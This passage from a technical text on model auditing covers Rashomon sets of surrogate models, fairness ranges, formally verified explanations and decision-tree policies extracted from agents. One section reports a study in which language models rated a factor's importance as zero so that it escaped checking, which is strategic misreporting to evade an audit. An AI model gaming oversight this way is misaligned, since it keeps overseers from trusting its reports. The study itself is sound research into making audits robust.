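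A certificate of optimality can only support a claim that specifies the class, the data, the objective and the threshold, such as "No list of up to three rules, built from these 100 conditions, predicts the blocked actions in this log with a fidelity of 0.90 or more." An exact search that runs to the end will either prove this claim or find a list that refutes it.

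## When many surrogates are equally good

A certificate of optimality does not show how many other surrogates score as well as the best one, or nearly as well. These surrogates may describe the model very differently, which Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains all the models in a class whose scores are within a chosen margin of the best.

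### Where the set ends

For surrogates, the set is

$$R_\varepsilon = \{\, e \in \mathcal{E} : L(e) \le L(e^*) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the class of surrogates, such as all lists of two rules, *L*(*e*) is the share of inputs on which *e* disagrees with the model, *e*\* is the best surrogate in the class, and ε is the margin. Some researchers instead use a relative margin, admitting every surrogate whose score is at most 1 + ε times the best score.

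Nobody can draw the boundary exactly without knowing the best score. Suppose a greedy search finds a list with a fidelity of 0.95, and the auditor wants every list within one percentage point of the best. If 0.95 is the best, the boundary is 0.94. If the search missed a list with a fidelity of 0.97, the boundary should be 0.96, and the greedy list does not belong to the set. An upper bound on the best score narrows the range of possible boundaries. If an exact search proves that no list exceeds 0.96, the boundary must lie between 0.94 and 0.95. Lists at 0.95 or above are then certainly in the set, those below 0.94 are certainly out, and the rest are undecided.

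Researchers who cannot find the best model measure the margin from a substitute. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses the best loss observed, and *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) uses a reference model that performs satisfactorily. An auditor can instead fix a fidelity level, such as 0.95, and ask for every surrogate that reaches it. This threshold does not depend on the best score, but only a search that accounts for the whole class can find every surrogate that meets it.

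Surrogates with similar fidelity can disagree with each other more often than either disagrees with the model. If the best rule list disagrees with the model on 5% of inputs and another disagrees on 6%, the two lists can differ on up to 11%. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (Mata, Kanamori and Arimura, 2022) measured such differences on the COMPAS reoffending data, using a version of CORELS that returns every good rule list instead of one. Among the lists within one percentage point of the best accuracy, one gave 11% of people a different prediction from the best list. For 29% of people, at least one of these lists gave a different prediction from the best list.

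Surrogates vary in the same way as those lists for predicting reoffending. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) trained neural networks to copy other models from their answers to queries, then sampled thousands of slight variants of each copy. On a task of predicting income from census records, with the settings that changed the copy least, some variants differed from the copy on 8% to 10% of people, and 20% to 74% of people received a different output from at least one variant. These are samples, so the full sets may vary more.

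### Listing every good tree

With only ten yes-or-no features, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ possible trees of depth four or less. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, introduced TreeFARMS, the first program to list every good tree in such a class. "Sparse" means that the score includes a penalty for each leaf. TreeFARMS extends the branch-and-bound program GOSDT and works in four steps:

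1. Run GOSDT to find the best score.
2. Multiply that score by 1 + ε to get the threshold.
3. Search again, discarding a group of trees only if its lower bound is above the threshold.
4. Assemble the trees by pairing left and right subtrees whose scores add up to no more than the threshold.

If the best score is 0.16, an ordinary search discards any group of trees with a lower bound of 0.17. With a margin of 10%, the threshold is 0.176, so TreeFARMS has to keep that group. It also switches off two of GOSDT's other bounds, which are safe in a search for the best tree but could remove nearly optimal trees.

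The next obstacle is the memory needed to store the trees. A tree's error count can take only about as many values as there are cases, so huge numbers of trees share the same score. TreeFARMS saves memory by storing subtrees with equal scores together and not repeating them.

On Monk2, a small benchmark, TreeFARMS found about 100 million trees within 10% of the best score in 46 seconds. In the same time, a method that samples trees at random, favouring those that fit well, found 488 different trees. Xin and colleagues also trained CART, GOSDT and random forests on many subsets of the data, which produced around 20,000 different trees. Most of the trees from the sampler and these other methods were not within 10% of the best score. Running a learner repeatedly therefore gives an auditor little idea of how many good surrogates exist.

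TreeFARMS requires the user to choose the margin in advance, and a margin that is too wide can produce an unmanageable set. On the COMPAS data, a margin of 15% with a small leaf penalty gave about a trillion trees. TreeFARMS also does not produce the trees in order of score, so a run that stops early may have missed the best ones.

Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, addressed both problems with SORTD, which lists trees from best to worst. For each question at the root, it keeps a sorted list of subtrees for each side. Suppose the two best left subtrees score 0.10 and 0.40, and the two best right subtrees score 0.10 and 0.32. The best combination scores 0.20. The next best must replace one subtree with the second best on that side, which gives either 0.42 or 0.50. SORTD returns the tree that scores 0.42 and keeps the other for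 later. It computes further combinations only when needed.

An auditor can therefore stop SORTD at any point and still have a complete set for a smaller margin. When both programs list the same full set, SORTD is up to 100 times faster and uses about a tenth of the memory.

| Program | Models | Data and margin | Size of the set | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorelsEnum (2022) | Lists of up to two rules and a default | COMPAS, 15 percentage points | 23,354 | about 1,000 seconds |
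| TreeFARMS (2022) | Sparse trees | Monk2, 10% of the best score | about 100 million | about 46 seconds |
| SORTD (2025) | Sparse trees up to depth five | 30 datasets, margins chosen to give a set size | up to 1 million | mostly under 10 seconds |

SORTD still accepts only yes-or-no features, and larger depths or many more features put the full set out of reach.

A complete set also helps with instability. The optimal tree can change when a few cases change, but Xin and colleagues proved that the new optimum stays inside the original set if the margin is wide enough. When someone removes *k* of *N* cases and the best score was *s*, a relative margin of 2*k*/(*Ns*) is sufficient. With 1,000 cases and a best score of 0.08, a margin of 10% covers the removal of any four cases. Anything an auditor reports as common to all the trees in the set is then also true of the tree that would have been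 optimal without those four.

### Two lists for one lending model

Suppose a lending model refuses anyone with debts above 10,000 euros, and anyone with both a credit history shorter than two years and an income below 30,000 euros. The model never receives the applicant's country of birth, a protected attribute (one that the law forbids lenders to use). The auditor's data do include it, because the auditor wants to check for discrimination.

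Of 1,000 applicants, 200 have debts above the limit, including 40 who were born abroad. The model treats the other 800 as follows:

| Born abroad | Short credit history | Refused | Granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 80 | 10 |
| yes | no | 0 | 20 |
| no | yes | 20 | 40 |
| no | no | 0 | 630 |

The auditor searches for the best list of two rules with one condition each. Two lists tie:

- **List A:** refuse if debts exceed 10,000, then refuse if born abroad, otherwise grant.
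- **List B:** refuse if debts exceed 10,000, then refuse if the credit history is short, otherwise grant.

List A wrongly refuses 30 applicants who were born abroad and wrongly grants 20 others. List B wrongly refuses 50 applicants with short histories and high incomes. Both have a fidelity of 0.95, but they disagree on 80 applicants.

Suppose an exact search returns list A and certifies that no list in the class does better. The certificate is correct, but it does not show that the model relies on country of birth. List A does well because most applicants born abroad who had short credit histories also had low incomes, so the search could just as well have returned list B.

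The lists also imply different gaps between the two groups' refusal rates. The model refuses 80% of applicants born abroad and 21% of the others, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap is 81 points under list A and 61 under list B. An auditor who knows each applicant's group should calculate the gap from the model's outputs instead of from a surrogate.

### Reporting the range

Exact search can do more than choose between the two lists. For any property φ, such as the gap in refusal rates or the importance of a feature, the auditor can calculate its lowest and highest value among all surrogates that reach a fidelity of τ:

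$$\Big[\min_{e \in \mathcal{E}_\tau} \varphi(e),\; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_\tau} \varphi(e)\Big] \qquad \text{where} \quad \mathcal{E}_\tau = \{\, e \in \mathcal{E} : \mathrm{fidelity}(e) \ge \tau \,\}$$

If lists A and B are the only ones with a fidelity of at least 0.95, the range for the gap is 61 to 81 points. The model's own gap is 59, which is outside that range. The range covers the gaps of surrogates of this class and fidelity, so it need not include the model's own.

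For feature importance, *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) calls this range "model class reliance". A common measure of importance is how much errors increase when the feature's values are shuffled among the inputs. In the example, the lowest importance of country of birth is zero because list B never uses it, so the auditor should report that a surrogate can be good without using the feature. If the lowest value were well above zero, every surrogate in the class would need the feature to reach that fidelity. This would be stronger evidence that the model uses the feature than a single optimal list, but the model might instead use something correlated with it that the auditor's data do not record.

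Xin and colleagues used the full set of trees to calculate such ranges exactly. In a survey about coupons for a bar, the features recording how often people went to bars had the highest minimum and maximum importance, so every good tree relied on them. On the COMPAS data, features based on prior offences were very important in some good trees. A report based on a single tree could not have distinguished these two cases.

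*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) sorts the available methods into those that enumerate the set, sample from it or search it for a particular property. They support different statements about the range:

| Method | What the auditor learns about the range |
|---|---|
| List every model in the set | The exact range of any property |
| Sample models from the set | The range is at least this wide |
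| Optimise the property with a proof | The exact range of that property |

Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, used the last method. They first found the lowest possible error with integer programming. They then solved for the smallest and largest disparity among models with error close to that minimum and size under a limit.

One of their tests used scoring systems to predict which credit card holders in Taiwan would default. A scoring system adds up whole-number points and predicts "yes" if the total passes a threshold. The disparity is the share of men predicted to default minus the share of women, so it is negative when the model predicts default more often for women. The margin runs from 0%, where only the most accurate models qualify, to 100%, where a model qualifies if it is at least as accurate as always giving the more common answer.

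| Margin | Up to 15 point values | Up to 9 point values |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.160 to 0.059 | no such model |
| 5% | −0.185 to 0.077 | −0.098 to −0.017 |
| 10% | −0.215 to 0.120 | −0.124 to −0.009 |
| 20% | −0.236 to 0.137 | −0.176 to 0.053 |

With 15 point values, even the narrowest margin allows models that favour either sex. With nine point values and a margin of 10%, both ends of the range are negative, and Langlade and colleagues conclude that discrimination against women is "certifiably inevitable". The evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, because the figures are averages over five samples and each proof holds only for its own sample. The upper end averages −0.009 with a standard deviation of 0.108, so in at least one sample some scoring system met both limits without predicting default more often for women.

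The samples were also small, with 500 people each, because the solver needed up to several hours of computing time per setting. If two groups of 250 both have a rate of about 20%, sampling error alone gives the gap between them a margin of about ±7 percentage points. An auditor who wants a range that holds for future inputs would need far more cases, and therefore a faster method.

### Which fairness results need exact search

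The best-known method for ranges of this kind, Fairness in the Rashomon Set (FaiRS), does not use exact search. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) introduced it in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*. FaiRS starts from an existing model, such as a bank's current credit score, and looks for the smallest or largest disparity among models that perform about as well. It sets a penalty for poor performance, solves a series of ordinary learning problems and adjusts the penalty after each one. The result is a random mixture of models, which the researchers reduce to at most two. They prove that, under certain conditions, the mixture's disparity is close to the lowest possible, with an error that shrinks as the sample grows.

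They applied FaiRS to COMPAS, comparing it with logistic regressions based on age and number of prior offences whose loss was within 1% of its own. Each figure is the average predicted risk for black defendants minus that for white defendants:

| Defendants compared | Lowest among good models | Highest among good models | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 |
| Those who reoffended | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
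| Those who did not | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 |

One of the paper's conclusions is that a model could perform about as well as COMPAS with a smaller disparity. Showing this doesn't require an exact search, because finding one such model is enough. An exact search is also unnecessary for the paper's experiment with loan applications to an Australian bank, which aimed to find a fairer replacement for a benchmark model.

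Two other conclusions are that no model in the set has a disparity as large as that of COMPAS, and that none removes the disparity among people who did not reoffend. Because they cover every model in the set, both need a bound on the whole class. The theorem behind FaiRS gives an approximate bound, but it applies to models that are good by a smooth measure of loss rather than by the number of errors. Langlade and colleagues argue that methods of this type understate how much good models can differ. A set defined by errors might therefore contain a model with a disparity of 0.194, or one with none. Exact search could settle this for a small class of models.

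Aïvodji and colleagues used FaiRS to calculate the range of unfairness among surrogates at fidelity levels from 70% to 98%. For surrogates of a neural network, the range was wider on census data about income than on the COMPAS data. An auditor would therefore learn less about fairness from a single surrogate on the census data.

### Who chooses the surrogate

When many surrogates are equally good, whoever presents one can choose which to show. In the lending example, the lender would rather show list B, and a critic would rather show list A. Aïvodji and colleagues found that an audited party can offer a surrogate that agrees closely with its model yet looks fairer than the model is. A certificate of optimality would not prevent this when several surrogates tie.

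The auditor should therefore either fit the surrogate itself or demand the range. If the auditor fits it, the other party can't choose which surrogate to show, but the program may still happen to return one of several equally good lists. The range deals with both problems, provided that the auditor sets the class, the features, the inputs and the fidelity level. If the audited party calculates the range, it should hand over the surrogates at both ends along with the proof. The auditor can test those two surrogates by running them, but needs the proof to know that no surrogate meeting the fidelity level lies outside the range.

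*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the related question of whether the audited party's explanation should determine what the auditor checks. In the study, language models answered questions and then rated the importance of each factor in the input. To check a rating, the researchers replaced the factor several times and counted how often the answer changed. They could check only some of the factors.

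Suppose replacing a factor changes the answer half the time, so its true importance is 0.5. The penalty is the squared difference between the rating and the share of changed answers in three trials. An honest rating of 0.5 still receives an average penalty of 0.083, because three trials give a noisy estimate. A rating of zero receives an average penalty of 0.333. If every factor is equally likely to be checked, the honest rating therefore has the lower expected penalty. But if the chance of a check starts at zero and rises with the rating, a factor rated zero is never checked and receives no penalty.

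When checks depended on the ratings, a simulated agent that maximised its score reported 63% of factors at their true importance and the other 37% as zero. When checks did not depend on the ratings, it reported every factor truthfully. Reserving 10% of the checks for factors chosen regardless of their ratings raised truthful reporting to about 98%.

The study supports audits that do not depend on what the model reports, but mostly on grounds of incentives. The five language models tested followed the simulated pattern almost perfectly when the prompt listed the payoff of each option. When they had to work out the payoffs from a description of the audit, they chose the truthful report much less often. The experiments concerned ratings of factors, not surrogates, and did not test how companies behave.

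A company that submits a surrogate would have a similar incentive. If the auditor tests only the features in the surrogate, the company can avoid a test by leaving a feature out. An auditor who receives list B should therefore also test country of birth, for example by checking whether the model takes it as an input and, if so, whether changing it alone ever changes a decision.

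## Explanations of single decisions checked against every input

A surrogate describes a model across many inputs and is usually wrong on some of them. A person refused by a lending model wants the reason for that one decision. An auditor with access to the model itself, not just its answers to queries, can give a reason that has no exceptions.

An abductive explanation is a set of input values that forces the model's output whatever the other inputs are. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, gives the condition, which in slightly different notation is

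$$\forall x \in F: \; \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in S} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \rightarrow \big(M(x) = c\big)$$

Here *v* is the input in question, *c* is the output that the model *M* gave it, *F* is the set of all possible inputs and *S* is the set of features in the explanation. Every input that has the same values as *v* on the features in *S* must also get the output *c*. This is a validity guarantee for a single decision. Listing every feature would always meet this condition, so the definition also requires *S* to be irreducible, meaning that removing any feature would break the guarantee.

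### Deleting one value at a time

The lending model from the previous section refuses anyone with debts above 10,000 euros, and anyone with both a credit history shorter than two years and an income below 30,000 euros. Suppose it refuses an applicant with debts of 12,000 euros, a one-year history and an income of 25,000 euros. A program starts with all three values and tries to delete each in turn. It deletes a value only if the model would refuse every possible applicant who shares the remaining values.

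| Value to delete | Values that remain | Could such an applicant get a loan? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | History, income | No | Delete |
| History | Income | Yes, with low debts and a long history | Keep |
| Income | History | Yes, with low debts and a high income | Keep |

The program returns "one-year history and income of 25,000", and neither value can be deleted. But this is not the smallest explanation. If the program had tried deleting the history first and then the income, both deletions would have succeeded, leaving only "debts of 12,000". The names for irreducible and smallest sets are easy to confuse. *FAME* (2026) calls them "minimal" and "minimum", while *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) calls them "subset-minimal" and "cardinally-minimal".

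The program needs to check each feature only once. If a set of values forces the output, any larger set containing it does too, so a value that couldn't be removed when more of the others were still in place can't become removable later. With 20 features, the program needs 20 checks, even though there are more than a million possible sets.

The search is greedy, meaning it never reverses a deletion. Its result is still provably valid and irreducible because each check covers every possible input, but it is not guaranteed to be the smallest set.

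That guarantee can take a lot of computation. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to check a set with how hard it is to find the smallest one. For a linear model, both tasks are fast. For a decision tree, checking is fast but finding the smallest set is NP-complete. For a neural network, even checking is hard in the worst case, and finding the smallest set would probably remain hard for a program that could solve any NP problem in a single step.

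Readable models need this check too. Marques-Silva gives an example of a decision tree from an optimal tree learner in which one path tests five features, although the values of two of them already determine the output. The certificate of optimality covers the tree's errors and size, so it does not guarantee that each path is the shortest reason for its decision. Rule lists can have the opposite problem, where the conditions of the rule that applied may not be enough to determine the output, because an input that meets them could also match an earlier rule with a different output.

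### Testing Anchor and LIME

Most programs that explain single decisions do not check every input. LIME (2016) fits a linear surrogate to the model's outputs on inputs near the one being explained and reports the features with the largest weights. Anchor (2018) looks for a short rule under which the output stays the same in a sample of similar inputs. Both only need to query the model.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, tested how often heuristic explanations are valid. They trained boosted tree models with 50 trees of depth three for each class. These models add up the trees' scores for each class and output the class with the highest total. The researchers translated each model into logical and arithmetic conditions, then used a solver to search for a counterexample to each explanation, which is an input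 that matches the explanation but gets a different output.

The solver can check an explanation against every input without trying them one by one. In a toy model that classifies animals with one tiny tree per class, giving milk adds 0.3615 to the score for "mammal". No other class can score above 0.2853, so the model classifies every possible animal that gives milk as a mammal.

The same toy model classified a pit viper as a reptile. Anchor explained this by the absence of hair, milk, teeth and fins. A toad in the dataset also has none of these, but the model classified it as an amphibian. A valid explanation needed six values: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

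On five real datasets, the solver found counterexamples to most explanations:

| Dataset | Decisions explained | LIME explanations with a counterexample | Anchor explanations with a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 5,579 | 61.3% | 80.5% |
| Lending | 4,414 | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| Recidivism (North Carolina) | 3,696 | 94.1% | 99.4% |
| COMPAS | 778 | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 85.3% | 99.7% |

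The lending model is the exception, probably because valid explanations of its decisions needed an average of only 1.4 of the nine features, which left little for LIME or Anchor to omit.

These percentages count explanations with at least one exception, so they do not show how common the exceptions are. A rule that holds for 99.9% of inputs counts the same as one that holds for half of them. Sampling can't rule out rare exceptions, so this is a stricter standard than Anchor was built to meet. However, Anchor's developers described an anchor as a rule under which changes to the other features "do not matter". Marques-Silva also cites a separate study that estimated how often such explanations lead to the wrong prediction and found the likelihood significant.

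### From boosted trees to neural networks

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) later extended the test to image classifiers. It allowed only small changes to the pixels outside the explanation, so inputs very unlike the original image did not count. Anchor's explanations were still valid for only 25% of images of handwritten digits, 17% of traffic signs and 3% of images in CIFAR-10, a set of everyday objects and animals. Each figure is based on 100 images.

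Their own program deletes pixels one at a time with an exact check. To save time, it first merges neurons that behave alike and keeps track of the error this could introduce. If a set of pixels forces the output of the smaller network, it also forces the output of the original. If the check fails, the program tests the counterexample on the original network. When the original still gives the same output, the program splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. Merging neurons cut the average time per image from 208 to 122 seconds for digits and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours for traffic signs. Anchor took less than a second for either.

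*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) covers networks with up to about 230,000 activations, the units that make a network hard to verify. These networks are large for the field but tiny compared with language models. A standard verified explanation took about four hours per digit and seven hours per CIFAR-10 image, with each check limited to 60 seconds.

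When a check runs out of time, the program keeps the pixel. The explanation is still valid but may contain pixels the program could have deleted. For the digits, the standard method kept an average of 452 of 784 pixels, all because of timeouts. A reader learns little from an explanation that covers more than half the image. De Palma and colleagues therefore report the undecided pixels separately and let them vary in later checks, which makes counterexamples easier to find. Their explanations contained 457 pixels, of which 207 had a counterexample and about 249 were undecided. Each explanation took roughly 75 minutes.

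### Inputs that cannot occur

The main objection to these tests is that many of the counterexamples are impossible. A check against every combination of values includes, for example, people recorded as both husbands and never married. An explanation that fails only on such inputs may still be good in practice. Valid explanations may also be longer than necessary, because they have to exclude these cases.

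Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, addressed this by adding background knowledge, written φ, to the condition:

$$\forall x \in F: \; \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in S} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \rightarrow \big[\varphi(x) \rightarrow (M(x) = c)\big]$$

The explanation now has to hold only for inputs that satisfy the constraint φ. Yu and colleagues built φ from if-then rules that had no exceptions in the training data, such as "if the relationship is husband, the status is married". With this rule, an explanation that includes "husband" no longer needs "married". For boosted trees, the average size of the smallest explanation fell from 5.0 to 2.8 features on the Adult data and from 3.9 to 3.1 on COMPAS.

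They then measured the correctness of LIME, Anchor and SHAP, a method that divides the credit for an output among the features. The averages cover 62 versions of 24 datasets:

| Method | Boosted trees, all inputs | Boosted trees, with rules | Neural networks, all inputs | Neural networks, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 38.3% | 60.6% | 8.2% | 47.9% |
| SHAP | 72.9% | 93.8% | 58.9% | 95.0% |
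| Anchor | 13.9% | 73.0% | 6.6% | 70.1% |

Impossible inputs therefore account for much of Anchor's poor result, but more than a quarter of its explanations still fail when those inputs are excluded. SHAP's high score is less impressive because Yu and colleagues counted every feature with a weight in favour of the decision as part of the explanation, and a longer list is more likely to be valid. Most of the correct explanations from all three methods were much longer than necessary.

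The rules can also be wrong. They were about 99% accurate on average on unseen data, but there were roughly 2,000 of them per dataset, so a real person could easily be an exception to one, and the guarantee does not cover that person. Yu and colleagues' program reports which rules each explanation relied on, so an auditor can reject an explanation that depends on a doubtful rule.

Whether to exclude unusual inputs depends on who can supply them. For a lender's paper forms, it is reasonable to exclude some with a rule about husbands. If anyone can send any combination of values to a system, an attacker can send combinations that never appeared in the data, so an auditor should count them.

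### Eleven blocks or fifteen

The digit classifier that Simas audited also shows how much the result can depend on which inputs are checked. On 510 held-out images, 11 of its 16 image blocks are enough to preserve every decision, but at least 15 are needed when every combination of block values is allowed. The audit covers all of a model's decisions rather than one, but in both cases the parts of the input that are kept must determine the output. The classifier, a decision tree, identified only 76.7% of unseen digits correctly. This did not affect the audit, which examined what determines the tree's output, whether or not that output is correct.

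Whenever two of the held-out images get different outputs, the auditor must keep at least one of the blocks on which they differ. Simas reduced these requirements to 19 and tried all 65,536 sets of blocks, which proved that the smallest set meeting every requirement has 11 blocks. A greedy search, which repeatedly added the block that met the most remaining requirements, also found a set of 11, so the proof of optimality did not change the answer.

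Allowing every combination of block values did, and then only block 13 was removable. Four of the blocks missing from the set of 11 were necessary, and Simas gives a counterexample pair for each. The inputs in one pair differ only in the top-left block, yet the tree classifies them as different digits. Anyone who sees only the 11 blocks can't tell these inputs apart. Some of the inputs don't look like plausible handwriting, and Simas notes that limiting the claim to plausible ones would require a new audit.

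Simas proves that ruling out every such pair is coNP-complete for compact logical circuits. The proof turns any logical formula into a system that reads the formula's conditions and one extra switch. The system accepts whenever the switch is off or the formula is true, and rejects otherwise. The switch can therefore be removed exactly when the formula is true under every combination of conditions. A fast way to check deletions would also quickly determine whether a formula is always true, and no known method does this quickly in every case.

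The digit classifier was easier to audit because each of the tree's 121 leaves covers a simple range of block values, which left at most 7,260 pairs of leaves to compare.

### When the reason given to a person changes

In all these studies, validity mattered more than optimality. Ignatiev and colleagues' data allow a direct comparison, because they corrected Anchor's explanations in two ways, once to get an irreducible set and once to get the smallest. The times are averages for repairing an invalid explanation:

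| Dataset | Features in Anchor's explanation | In an irreducible valid one | In the smallest valid one | Time for irreducible | Time for smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 0.4 s | 1.6 s |
| Lending | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 s | 0.4 s |
| Recidivism | 3.3 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.3 s | 1.2 s |
| COMPAS | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 0.1 s | 0.2 s |
| German credit | 2.2 | 9.0 | 6.3 | 8.3 s | 63.0 s |

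On COMPAS, making the explanations valid doubled their average length, while finding the smallest ones removed less than one feature. Optimality shortened explanations substantially only on the German credit data, by an average of 2.7 features.

A validity check can give the person affected a true reason in place of a false one. If the lender tells the refused applicant that the reason was a one-year credit history, the applicant can point to people with equally short histories who got loans. A valid reason must also include the applicant's low income. Searching for the smallest valid set of features would then change the reason from "short history and low income" to "high debts", but both are true.

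A single decision can have several irreducible explanations, as *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) notes, so a lender with a legal duty to state every principal reason can't safely report only one. The applicant also needs all of them, because getting a different output requires changing at least one value in every irreducible set. Here that means reducing the debts and also either building a longer history or earning more. If the lender reported only the smallest set, the applicant could pay off the debts, reapply the next month and be refused again.

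## Decision trees that stand in for an agent's policy

The previous section covered explanations of single decisions, but an agent makes a series of decisions, each of which affects the situation it faces next. A small decision tree can describe such an agent or replace it, and a search that is exact for one purpose may be useless for the other.

### States, actions and return

Researchers usually model an agent's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state, such as a position on a grid, and its policy picks an action. The environment then moves the agent to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and gives it a reward. The return is the total reward over a run, with later rewards usually counting for less:

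$$\text{return} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. A decision tree can serve as a policy if it tests features of the state and each leaf holds an action.

An agent's actions affect which states it meets, whereas a lending model receives the same applications whichever surrogate the auditor fits. If a tree controls a robot and turns left where the original agent would have turned right, the robot may reach states that it never reaches under the agent. The tree's fidelity therefore depends on whether the states come from runs controlled by the tree or by the agent.

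### How VIPER copies a teacher

The best-known method for turning an agent into a tree is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. It starts from a trained policy, the teacher, which is usually a neural network. It also needs the teacher's estimates of *Q*(*s*, *a*), the return to expect from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the teacher afterwards. VIPER then works in rounds:

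1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits. In the first round this is the teacher, and in later rounds it is the latest tree.
2. Ask the teacher which action it would take in each of these states, and add the answers to those from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training sample from the collection, favouring states where a wrong action is costly.
4. Fit a tree to the sample with the greedy program CART.
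5. After a fixed number of rounds, return the best tree from any round.

Collecting states from the tree's own runs shows the teacher the situations that the tree's mistakes lead to. The weight of a state in step 3 is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where *V*(*s*) is the expected return if the teacher acts. If the teacher expects a return of 10 and the worst action would bring 0, the weight is 10. If every action leads to the same return, the weight is zero.

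Bastani and colleagues use a corridor to prove that counting a tree's disagreements with its teacher is not enough to judge how well the tree performs. The agent starts in the middle, with 99 squares on each side. A side door one square before the left end leads to a reward of 300, and the right end gives 299.5. The teacher walks left and takes the door. A tree that always walks left agrees with the teacher on 99 of the 100 squares it visits but earns nothing because it walks past the door, while a tree that always walks right agrees on only one of its 100 squares and earns 299.5.

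The weights also make the trees smaller. On a version of the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, compared with 7,967 for an older method without the weights, but few people could read a tree of either size.

### The tree with the highest return

VIPER gives no guarantee that its tree is the best of its size. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, search for that tree directly. Their method, OMDT, is an integer program that maximises the expected return of a tree under a size limit. Its main variables are *x*(*s*, *a*), the discounted number of times that the policy takes action *a* in state *s*:

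$$\max \sum_{s,a} x_{s,a}\, r_{s,a} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a x_{s,a} - \gamma \sum_{s',a} P(s \mid s',a)\, x_{s',a} = p_0(s) \;\text{ for every } s$$

Here *r*(*s*, *a*) is the average reward for the action, *P* gives the probabilities of moving between states, and *p*₀ gives the probability of starting in each state. Under the constraint, the agent can leave a state only as often as it starts there or arrives from elsewhere.

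Without further constraints, the solution could be a policy of any complexity. OMDT therefore adds binary variables that assign one question to each internal node of the tree and one action to each leaf. It sets *x*(*s*, *a*) to zero unless *a* is the action at the leaf that *s* reaches. A standard solver then runs branch and bound until the value of the best tree found equals the upper bound. Dynamic programming would not work because changing the action in one leaf changes how often the agent reaches the other leaves.

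Vos and Verwer compared OMDT with VIPER in 13 small environments. Both methods built trees of depth three, with at most seven questions and eight leaves, and had up to two hours for each run. VIPER's teacher was the best policy with no limit on size. The table shows average returns over three runs, on a scale where 0 matches random actions and 1 matches the teacher.

| Environment | States | VIPER | OMDT | Time for OMDT's proof |
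|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake, 4×4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 2 seconds |
| Frozen lake, 8×8 | 64 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 98 seconds |
| Frozen lake, 12×12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 | no proof |
| Inventory management | 101 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 42 minutes |
| 3D navigation | 125 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5 minutes |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 50 seconds |
| Traffic lights | 361 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 20 minutes |
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 7 minutes |
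| Computer network, tree-shaped | 128 | 0.57 | 0.70 | no proof |
| Computer network 1 | 256 | 0.88 | 0.92 | no proof |
| Computer network 2 | 256 | 0.59 | 0.58 | no proof |
| Tiger and antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 | no proof |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 | no proof |

OMDT proved its tree optimal in seven environments, so VIPER's optimality gap is known there. The gap was zero to two decimals in three of them and largest on XOR, at 0.66. On the 12×12 frozen lake, OMDT ran out of time before proving its score of 0.68 optimal, so VIPER's gap could be larger than the 0.49 shown. On tic-tac-toe, VIPER found a much better tree in 21 seconds than OMDT found in two hours.

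### Why imitation wastes leaves

VIPER failed on XOR and on the frozen lake for different reasons. In the XOR environment, the right action depends on two features together, and CART cannot detect that dependence (see the confirmation log). Replacing CART with an exact tree learner should fix the XOR failure.

VIPER's eight-leaf tree did not solve the frozen lake, where the agent has to cross a grid without falling into holes and the ice sometimes moves it sideways. The teacher policy often travels through the right-hand part of the grid, and VIPER used some of its leaves to copy what the teacher does there. But a tree of that size could not follow the teacher's whole route, and the resulting policy never reached that part of the grid. That left too few leaves for the places the policy did reach, and it fell into holes on the left. OMDT instead used its leaves on states that its own tree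 visits.

VIPER's weights do not prevent this, because they depend on *Q*(*s*, *a*), which assumes that the teacher takes over after the mistake. VIPER therefore values each state by what the teacher could still achieve from it. In theory, imitation finds the best policy given enough data, but only if the student can express everything the teacher does. A tree with eight leaves cannot, so more running time would not help.

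### When the environment is a black box

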